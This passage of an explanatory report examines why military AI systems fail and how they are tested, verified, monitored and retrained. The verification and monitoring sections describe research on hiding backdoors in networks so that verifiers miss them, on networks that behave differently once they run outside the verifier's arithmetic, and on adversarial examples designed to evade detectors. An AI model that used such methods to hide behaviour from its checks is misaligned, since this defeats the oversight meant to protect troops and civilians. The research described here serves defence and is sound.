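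Iraq could have exploited the clock error by waiting until a battery had run for more than a day. It would have had to know about the error and when the crew had last restarted the computer, and nothing suggests that it did. Once the Army had installed the correction, waiting would have gained nothing. By contrast, an opponent of the detector can use a computer to search for useful flaws, often without access to the real model, and a repair may only force the opponent to search again. In the Go experiments, newly trained attackers beat every defence.

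### Programs that fail together

Engineers often protect critical equipment by duplicating it. Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so some engineers use N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

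In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs.

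Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

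About half of the bugs affected two or more programs. In one case, the program had to determine whether three radar points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Programs from both universities shared such mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson attribute the shared mistakes to difficult parts of the problem rather than to an unclear specification. They caution that they tested only one small application, and that N-version programming may still help, even if less than the theory predicts.

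Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. When deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the first circle can be several times as large as the second.

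Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, though Ron and colleagues take it as strong evidence for the method. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387. The other figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a single flaw that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. If so, a random program has a 38% chance of having the flaw, and a random group of three has a 31% chance that at least two of its programs have it. Voting is therefore much better at removing mistakes that few programs make than ones that many share.

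### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An analyst who checks one chatbot's answer against another's would therefore see them disagree in only about 40% of the cases where both are wrong.

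This agreement does not prove that the models share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such finding depends on what one counts as independent, because models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts. People who have never met can also fall for the same tempting wrong answer. The objection is a good one for anyone who wants to know the cause, but it changes little for the analyst, because two models that fail on the same questions are a poor check on each other whatever the reason.

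Forecasts are weaker evidence that models share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But forecasters who use the same public information should be surprised by the same events, so their errors would be highly correlated even if they reasoned perfectly.

With copies of a single model, the overlap is larger still. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth roughly

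N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Suppose 100 drones carry the same detector, and on 1% of days the enemy uses a camouflage pattern that the detector cannot see. All 100 drones fail on those days and work on the rest. If each drone instead had a different detector, with its own blind spot that the enemy hit on 1% of days, one drone would fail on an average day and all 100 would practically never fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a commander can plan for losing one drone a day much more easily than for losing the whole fleet at once.

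Copies of ordinary software also share flaws. Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and adding more would not have fixed the clock error they had in common. But the batteries differed in how long each had been running, so a crew that restarted its computer in the morning was safe from the error for the day. Drones with the same detector have no such difference when they all look at the same camouflage.

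Buying detectors from several suppliers helps only if the detectors have different flaws. Suppliers who train on the same public images may all produce detectors that learn the same shortcut. Equally accurate models can make different mistakes, as the 50 versions of an image recogniser described earlier did, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often does not produce this variety unless developers aim for it. A buyer would have to test whether the detectors miss the same vehicles.

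### Why vulnerability catalogues fit models badly

Defenders of ordinary software rely on shared catalogues. The CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, and the related CWE list groups weaknesses by type. An administrator can look up a CVE number, check whether the installed version has the vulnerability and install the version that fixes it.

The Patriot clock fault would have been easy to describe in a vulnerability database, although it was not known as a security hole. It affected versions before the one released on 16 February 1991, which fixed it. The fault mattered after about 20 hours of running, and the workaround was a restart. An entry for the missed tank would be mostly blank. The developers may not know which images trigger the miss, a model derived from theirs may have the flaw to a lesser degree, and the next version may fix this miss but introduce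 others. It is also unclear what should count as one flaw. The list would be endless if every adversarial image had its own number, but an administrator would learn nothing about a particular detector from a single entry for "adversarial examples".

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviewed existing catalogues of AI flaws. The closest counterpart to CVE, the AI Vulnerability Database, listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of specific cases. One report describes a model that rates the sentence "This film was filmed in" differently depending on the country that follows. This flaw lacks the clear boundary and simple fix of a typical software vulnerability.

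The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026. It records harm that has occurred or nearly occurred, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors often leave the optional fields on technical causes blank. MITRE ATLAS instead describes methods of attack. This suits learned models better because a method such as data poisoning applies to many models, even though each responds differently.

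None of this applies to bugs in the software around a model. The unsafe loading mode in PyTorch, for example, has a CVE number, a list of affected versions and a fix. Secrecy adds a further problem for armed forces when the flaw is in the model itself. Companies often disclose a vulnerability once customers can fix it. A military that disclosed which types of camouflage its detector misses would tell the enemy about a weakness that retraining might only partly remove.

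### Ding's case that the problem is old

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in 2024 that how armed forces buy software explains many of their accidents, and military AI could easily repeat the pattern. The usual explanations begin after a system enters service. According to normal accidents theory, mishaps are inevitable in complex systems that leave little time to react, while research on high-reliability organisations stresses training and a safety culture. Ding's *Machine Failing* examines the years before that, when contractors consult operators late and so leave confusing displays unfixed and dangerous habits of use unnoticed.

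On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to subtract altitudes recorded at different times themselves. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

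Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and had argued fiercely for such an indicator. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came to one meeting of a few hours. Testing did not make up for this, because the layout of the test ranges let crews guess when and from where a simulated attack would come.

A rival account of the mistake fits normal accidents theory better. The computer may have given the airliner a new track number, and the old one may have passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Ding replies that even if this happened, the software should have alerted the crew to the change.

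The destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. Its steering system used touch screens, and its backup mode let sailors at different stations take control, so the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy's human factors specialists had no part in modernising the system. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls. The McCain's crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on the system. Ding accepts this but argues that the system would have been prone to accidents even with better sailors.

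He also describes a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The number of flights overwhelmed the program, but within 12 hours the developers had made several fixes with advice from the people running the airlift.

These cases are a strong argument that early contact with users prevents accidents, and the argument also applies to newer systems. In the Minab case, an analyst's correction never reached the target database. The Patriot office assumed that crews did not run their computers for days at a time, and talking to a crew could have corrected that assumption.

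The evidence for a general theory is still thin. *Machine Failing* has four main cases, all American, and three of them are accidents that Ding already knew about. Without a count of systems that contractors developed in the same way and that worked safely, nobody can say how much this approach raises the risk. Dhahran also fits the theory only partly. Users did discover the clock error, and the Army released a correction five days after receiving their data. The remaining failures were a vague warning and slow delivery of the correction. Ding accepts that today's AI differs from older software in many ways and that those differences are worth studying.

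### Which differences remain

Ding's advice suits the old problem better than the new one. With enough early contact with operators, developers would have learned that Patriot crews left their computers on for days, that sailors needed to see whether an aircraft was climbing, and that crews wanted physical controls. They could have written each of these into a specification and checked the finished system against it. Operators could just as easily tell the detector's developers about the missed tank, but the developers would then have only one more labelled image, not a rule that covers every half-hidden tank.

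The missing specification is therefore a real difference between learned models and ordinary software, and better purchasing would not remove it. It also remains largely true, at least in large networks, that flaws are hard to locate and repairs have wide effects, because each parameter serves many purposes. Both problems become milder as networks get smaller.

Learned models differ from ordinary software only in degree on reproducibility and test coverage, since ordinary programs can also fail unpredictably and pass tests that look thorough. Ordinary software has shared failures too. Knight and Leveson found them in short programs written by people, and every copy of a program carries the same bugs. Adversaries can find undiscovered flaws in large programs as well as in learned models, but fixing a flaw in a program usually removes it, while attackers can often find a variation that works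 on a retrained model.

These differences also make Ding's remedy harder to apply. Kessel Run's developers could try their changes on a separate copy of the planning tool and ask users whether it now did what they needed. A team can retrain and release a detector just as fast, but the people who reported the missed tank can confirm only that the new version finds that tank, and they cannot know which vehicles it has stopped finding.

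## Testing, monitoring and repair

Armed forces have no full specification to check a learned model against, so they rely on partial safeguards. They can test the model, prove some facts about it mathematically, monitor it in use, retrain it when it fails and have people check its answers. None of these shows that a system is safe in general, but each supports a narrower claim.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

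Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out that value with 95% confidence. At the limit,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

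p ≈ 3 / n

At 95% confidence, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about one in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that on American roads at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Weapons testers have far fewer trials. If a force fires 30 missiles and all of them work, it can claim with the same confidence only that fewer than about 10% would fail.

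Testers can get a larger sample by counting video frames, but neighbouring frames are not independent. If the errors in 100 frames from one flight have a correlation of 0.5, those frames are equivalent to only about two independent trials, by the earlier formula for correlated forecasters. The 3,000 frames from 30 such flights are equivalent to about 59 trials, which support a failure rate below 5% rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

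The rule also assumes that the test has the same mix of conditions as the field. Suppose a detector passes 3,000 independent trials in clear weather, but 10% of wartime images show snow. Its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%, and more trials in clear weather would barely lower that figure. Testers have to test each condition separately, so ten conditions need about 30,000 trials.

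The rule fails more badly against an adaptive enemy, because *p* is an average and the enemy looks for the worst case. If one camouflage pattern in 1,000 defeats the detector, random tests will show a failure rate of about 0.1%. But an enemy who finds that pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the detector will miss them all. Testers can hire people to search for such patterns, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because the searchers didn't choose their attempts at random and the enemy may search for longer.

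### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification proves that every input in a stated range produces an acceptable output. The toy detector described earlier, with score = 4 × shape + 2 × sand − 3, gives a simple example. If an object's shape value is at least 0.9, its score is lowest when shape is exactly 0.9 and there is no sand:

4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 − 3 = 0.6

This is positive, so the detector classifies every such object as a military vehicle, whatever it stands on. This one-line calculation proves the result for infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

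Real networks are harder to check because the weighted sum changes with the pattern of active nodes, as in the Norwegian traffic model. With 300 nodes, there are 2^300 possible patterns, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues found a way to rule out most patterns without checking each one. They applied it to 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 nodes and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also found an input on which one network broke a different rule.

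Verification software has since handled much larger networks. An annual competition has included VGG16, an image recogniser with about 138 million parameters. But competitors try to prove only that its answer stays the same when a few pixels of a particular image change slightly, which does not show that the original answer was right. Collision avoidance suits formal verification because engineers can specify what advice would be dangerous at a given distance, but they cannot write a comparable specification for recognising a tank. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

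A proof can also be wrong about the program that actually runs, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the order of a sum can change its result:

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Near 100 million, this format can represent only every eighth whole number, so the 1 disappears in the first line. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic gives 1 in both cases.

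Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to show that a verifier's proof can be false. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. Then they searched near the limit of the changes covered by the proof and found altered images that the network classified differently. Because they deliberately chose borderline cases, their result does not show that false proofs are common.

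A saboteur can deliberately exploit rounding errors to deceive a verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks containing very large numbers that nearly cancel, which let them hide a backdoor that a leading verifier missed. Adding a tiny random change to the weights defeated this particular trick. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that even verifiers that allow for their own rounding can be fooled. The computer in the field may add numbers in a different order or with different precision from the verifier. The team built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

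If a network was trained honestly, a proof with a safety margin larger than the possible rounding error may be enough. A proof for a model from an untrusted supplier would have to cover the exact arithmetic of the computer that will run it. Engineers who later compress the model or move it to another chip would need a new proof.

### Monitoring a system in use

A monitor can check whether each input resembles the training data and warn the operator if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared many such methods on everyday photographs. One leading method had an AUROC score of about 0.96 on pictures very unlike the training images, but only about 0.78 on pictures of similar objects from unfamiliar classes. As with the AUROC scores for the patch detector AutoDetect, guessing gives 0.5.

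A monitor with these scores would miss many unfamiliar images. Suppose the suspicion values for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and operators tolerate false warnings on 5% of familiar images. The monitor would catch about 80% of the unfamiliar images that are very different from the familiar ones, but only 29% of those that are similar. An enemy's new tank is closer to the second case, because it looks much like older tanks.

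The enemy can also try to fool the monitor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them by designing attacks that took the detector into account.

Other monitors look for gradual changes across many inputs. If a detector normally labels 20% of vehicles as military and the share rises to 35%, its accuracy may have fallen, or the enemy may be preparing an offensive. People have to check a sample of the images to find out which, and they may have little time to do so during an offensive.

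Another approach, called runtime assurance, leaves the learned model in control only while a simpler, trusted controller could still prevent an accident. The Department of Defense (2025) lists it in its guidebook for testing autonomous systems, along with continuous and adversarial testing. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system uses the same principle to protect human pilots. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic pull-up, compares that path with a terrain map, and takes over when waiting any longer would mean a crash. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

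The trusted controller has to take over early enough. A drone flying at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a maximum braking rate *a*, needs a stopping distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 50 metres to stop. If its sensors can detect a power line only from 40 metres away, it will hit the line even if the controller has no bugs.

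Runtime assurance works best when the danger is easy to calculate and a safe action is available. A controller that blocks strikes inside protected zones would not have saved the school in Minab if its zones came from the same outdated database. Holding fire is not a safe action when a missile is approaching. An enemy who knows when the controller takes over may also be able to trigger it, for example by steering a cheap decoy towards a drone until the drone turns back.

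### Retraining and its side effects

As the toy detector's retraining showed, fixing one mistake can cause others, and this can happen even when the model improves on average. Suppose developers test the old and new versions of a detector on the same 10,000 images.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

An update can raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 92% and still make it fail on 300 images that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) calls these cases negative flips and reduces them by training the new model to match the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was correct. Developers have to use this method carefully, because a new model that matches the old one too closely may also copy its shortcuts.

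Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate update can make people and software perform worse together, because users may have learned when to trust the old version. An operator who learned that the old detector was reliable at dusk will keep trusting the new one at dusk, even if the 300 new mistakes occur then.

The 3/n rule applies to one fixed model, so every update needs fresh tests. If a team updates its detector weekly and wants to support a claim that each version fails less than once in 1,000 trials, it needs about 156,000 trials a year. Repeating old tests takes less work and shows whether known failures have returned. But if the developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, those tests no longer measure how it handles new inputs.

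Testing more versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a team tests 20 such versions independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A report that mentions only the successful test would look convincing.

The Department of Defense manual for operational testing calls for the hidden test dataset to grow over time, and requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the data and to return to an earlier version if the current one performs badly. Going back is much quicker than retraining, but it restores the older version's flaws, which the enemy may already know.

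### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, a mistake known as automation bias. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets.

Each participant judged whether ten pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured automation bias only on the five easier pictures, which showed enough detail for participants to check the advice themselves.

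| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer, "extensively tested" source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are based on trials with right advice as well as trials with wrong advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were still less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

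Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion, or unjustified distrust of a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because although they say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, the cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected from counting every easier picture with AI advice. The 44.4% would then include many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

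The gap in automation bias is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. The groups also took part in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused the gap.

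The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the source had been well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is sensible, but it makes the cadets dependent on honest test reports. A contractor that overstates how well it has tested a system will mislead the users who pay attention to such claims.

Military work can be much harder to check than these pictures. Officials found the mistake about the Chinese ship only when they went back to the underlying intelligence. The experiment also took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how an operator behaves after hundreds of correct alerts in a row. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a detector's error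 rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its operators relax and the share of errors they catch falls from 60% to 20%. The share of its answers that are wrong and get past the operator stays at 4%.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has paid for two programmes on attacks against AI. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ran from about 2020 to 2024, worked on defences against adversarial examples and poisoned data, including improved forms of adversarial training. It also produced public tools for testing such defences:

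- Armory, a platform that runs attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions.
- Additions to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.

DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The tools are probably the programme's most useful product, because a military buyer can use them to check a contractor's claims. The programme did not produce the general guarantee mentioned in its name, and attacks designed to defeat a particular defence still often succeed.

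Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) began in 2025. GARD mostly studied models and datasets, whereas SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses. The team is to test complete ground and air systems that the armed forces expect to field within one to three years, combining physical tricks with adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. This is closer to what an enemy would do, since an enemy has no reason to use only one method. DARPA does not appear to have published SABER's success rates, and may keep them secret because they would also help an attacker.

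### American and British rules

The Department of Defense manual requires that tests of whether a system can survive in combat include data poisoning, inputs designed to evade the model, and attempts to extract information from it. Testers must have access to the training data and technical details of the model, and must check whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, so these procedures do not cover an agent that flies a fighter or a chatbot that analyses intelligence.

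Browne and Bailey propose adding a set of gates to the existing technology readiness levels. Before deployment, a system would have to meet a minimum standard in five areas: alignment with commanders' intentions, evidence from testing, governance, data, and the preparation of its users. A strong score in one area could not make up for a failure in another, which would help prevent the deployment of a detector that scores well on poor data. They admit that there is no obvious point at which a system is "aligned" enough, and that thorough testing may require thousands of simulated missions.

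Britain's main directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers the whole life of a system and is not limited to supervised learning. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards for approval. The American manual has more detailed instructions for testers, particularly about datasets, but less about who has to accept a risk. There appears to be no public survey of how closely British projects follow the directive.

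### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The American manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, or over $3 million for each post cut. Most of the savings must therefore come from something other than salaries, perhaps support contracts.

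Sources disagree on the size of the office before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Military Times reported 82 civilians in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts by unit that add up to 89. (GAO, the congressional watchdog that investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, is now called the Government Accountability Office.) Accounts agree that 30 posts remained after the cuts, and GAO's list shows 45 by January 2026.

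The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's list of posts, the workload rose from about three programmes per civilian post to almost six, then fell to about four. Some programmes left the office's list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so not all of the drop reflects lost oversight.

The office's staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They warned that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. A stop-work order on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that quotes GAO.

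Newer projects may get the least attention. The office received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid some tests. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and abuse, notes that the order also ended the office's permission to hire contractors, who had supplied expertise its own staff lacked. Such expertise is scarce in some fields, including AI.

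These warnings come from people with an interest in the office's survival, and nobody has yet linked the cuts to a particular failure. Such a link would be hard to find, because a flaw that testers missed usually looks the same as one they had no time to look for. The armed services' own test teams still carry out the tests.

GAO's earlier report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found problems that predate the cuts. Pentagon policies did not fully reflect four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The gaps were largest in the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO also checked documents from selected weapon programmes and found no evidence that the programmes followed these practices.

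GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejection came from the Navy, which did not agree that test plans should include agreements for continuing user feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The Vincennes and McCain cases suggest that the Navy would gain a lot from such feedback.

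### Ten AI projects and the case for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI first" force and a wartime pace of development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department was carrying out its earlier promises of responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically or process surveillance data.

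Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage.

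Every system has risks, so the teams that identified some in six of the projects may have looked harder than the others, and those projects are not necessarily the most worrying. The uncertainty about monitoring is more serious, because monitoring needs data links, storage and staff that are difficult to add later. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

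The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, is also short of staff. Only three of its ten posts were filled in February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April, and that a council meant to share solutions between projects did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

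Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race, and that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks. GAO found in June 2025 that the average expected time for 79 major weapon programmes to deliver their first capabilities was about 12 years. Slow testing can even make a learned model useless. If an enemy changes its camouflage every month and testing takes two months, the detector will always be out of date by the time it is approved.

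Critics reply that testing is part of making a weapon work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, and that troops need to know a system's limits to decide when to use it. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that the Pentagon seemed to be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. GAO also disputes that tests are the main source of delay. It says programmes often start with unrealistic plans, and testing exposes the problems.

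The critics have the better argument about staff, because faster testing needs more automation and more people who understand AI, and the cuts removed expertise. The case for speed is stronger when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A tool that drafts routine memos can go into use after light testing and improve from its users' complaints, but the first complaint about a weapon may come after someone has died. The Department of Defense manual already bases the amount of testing on the mission's risk, but somebody still has to assess that risk and check the results.
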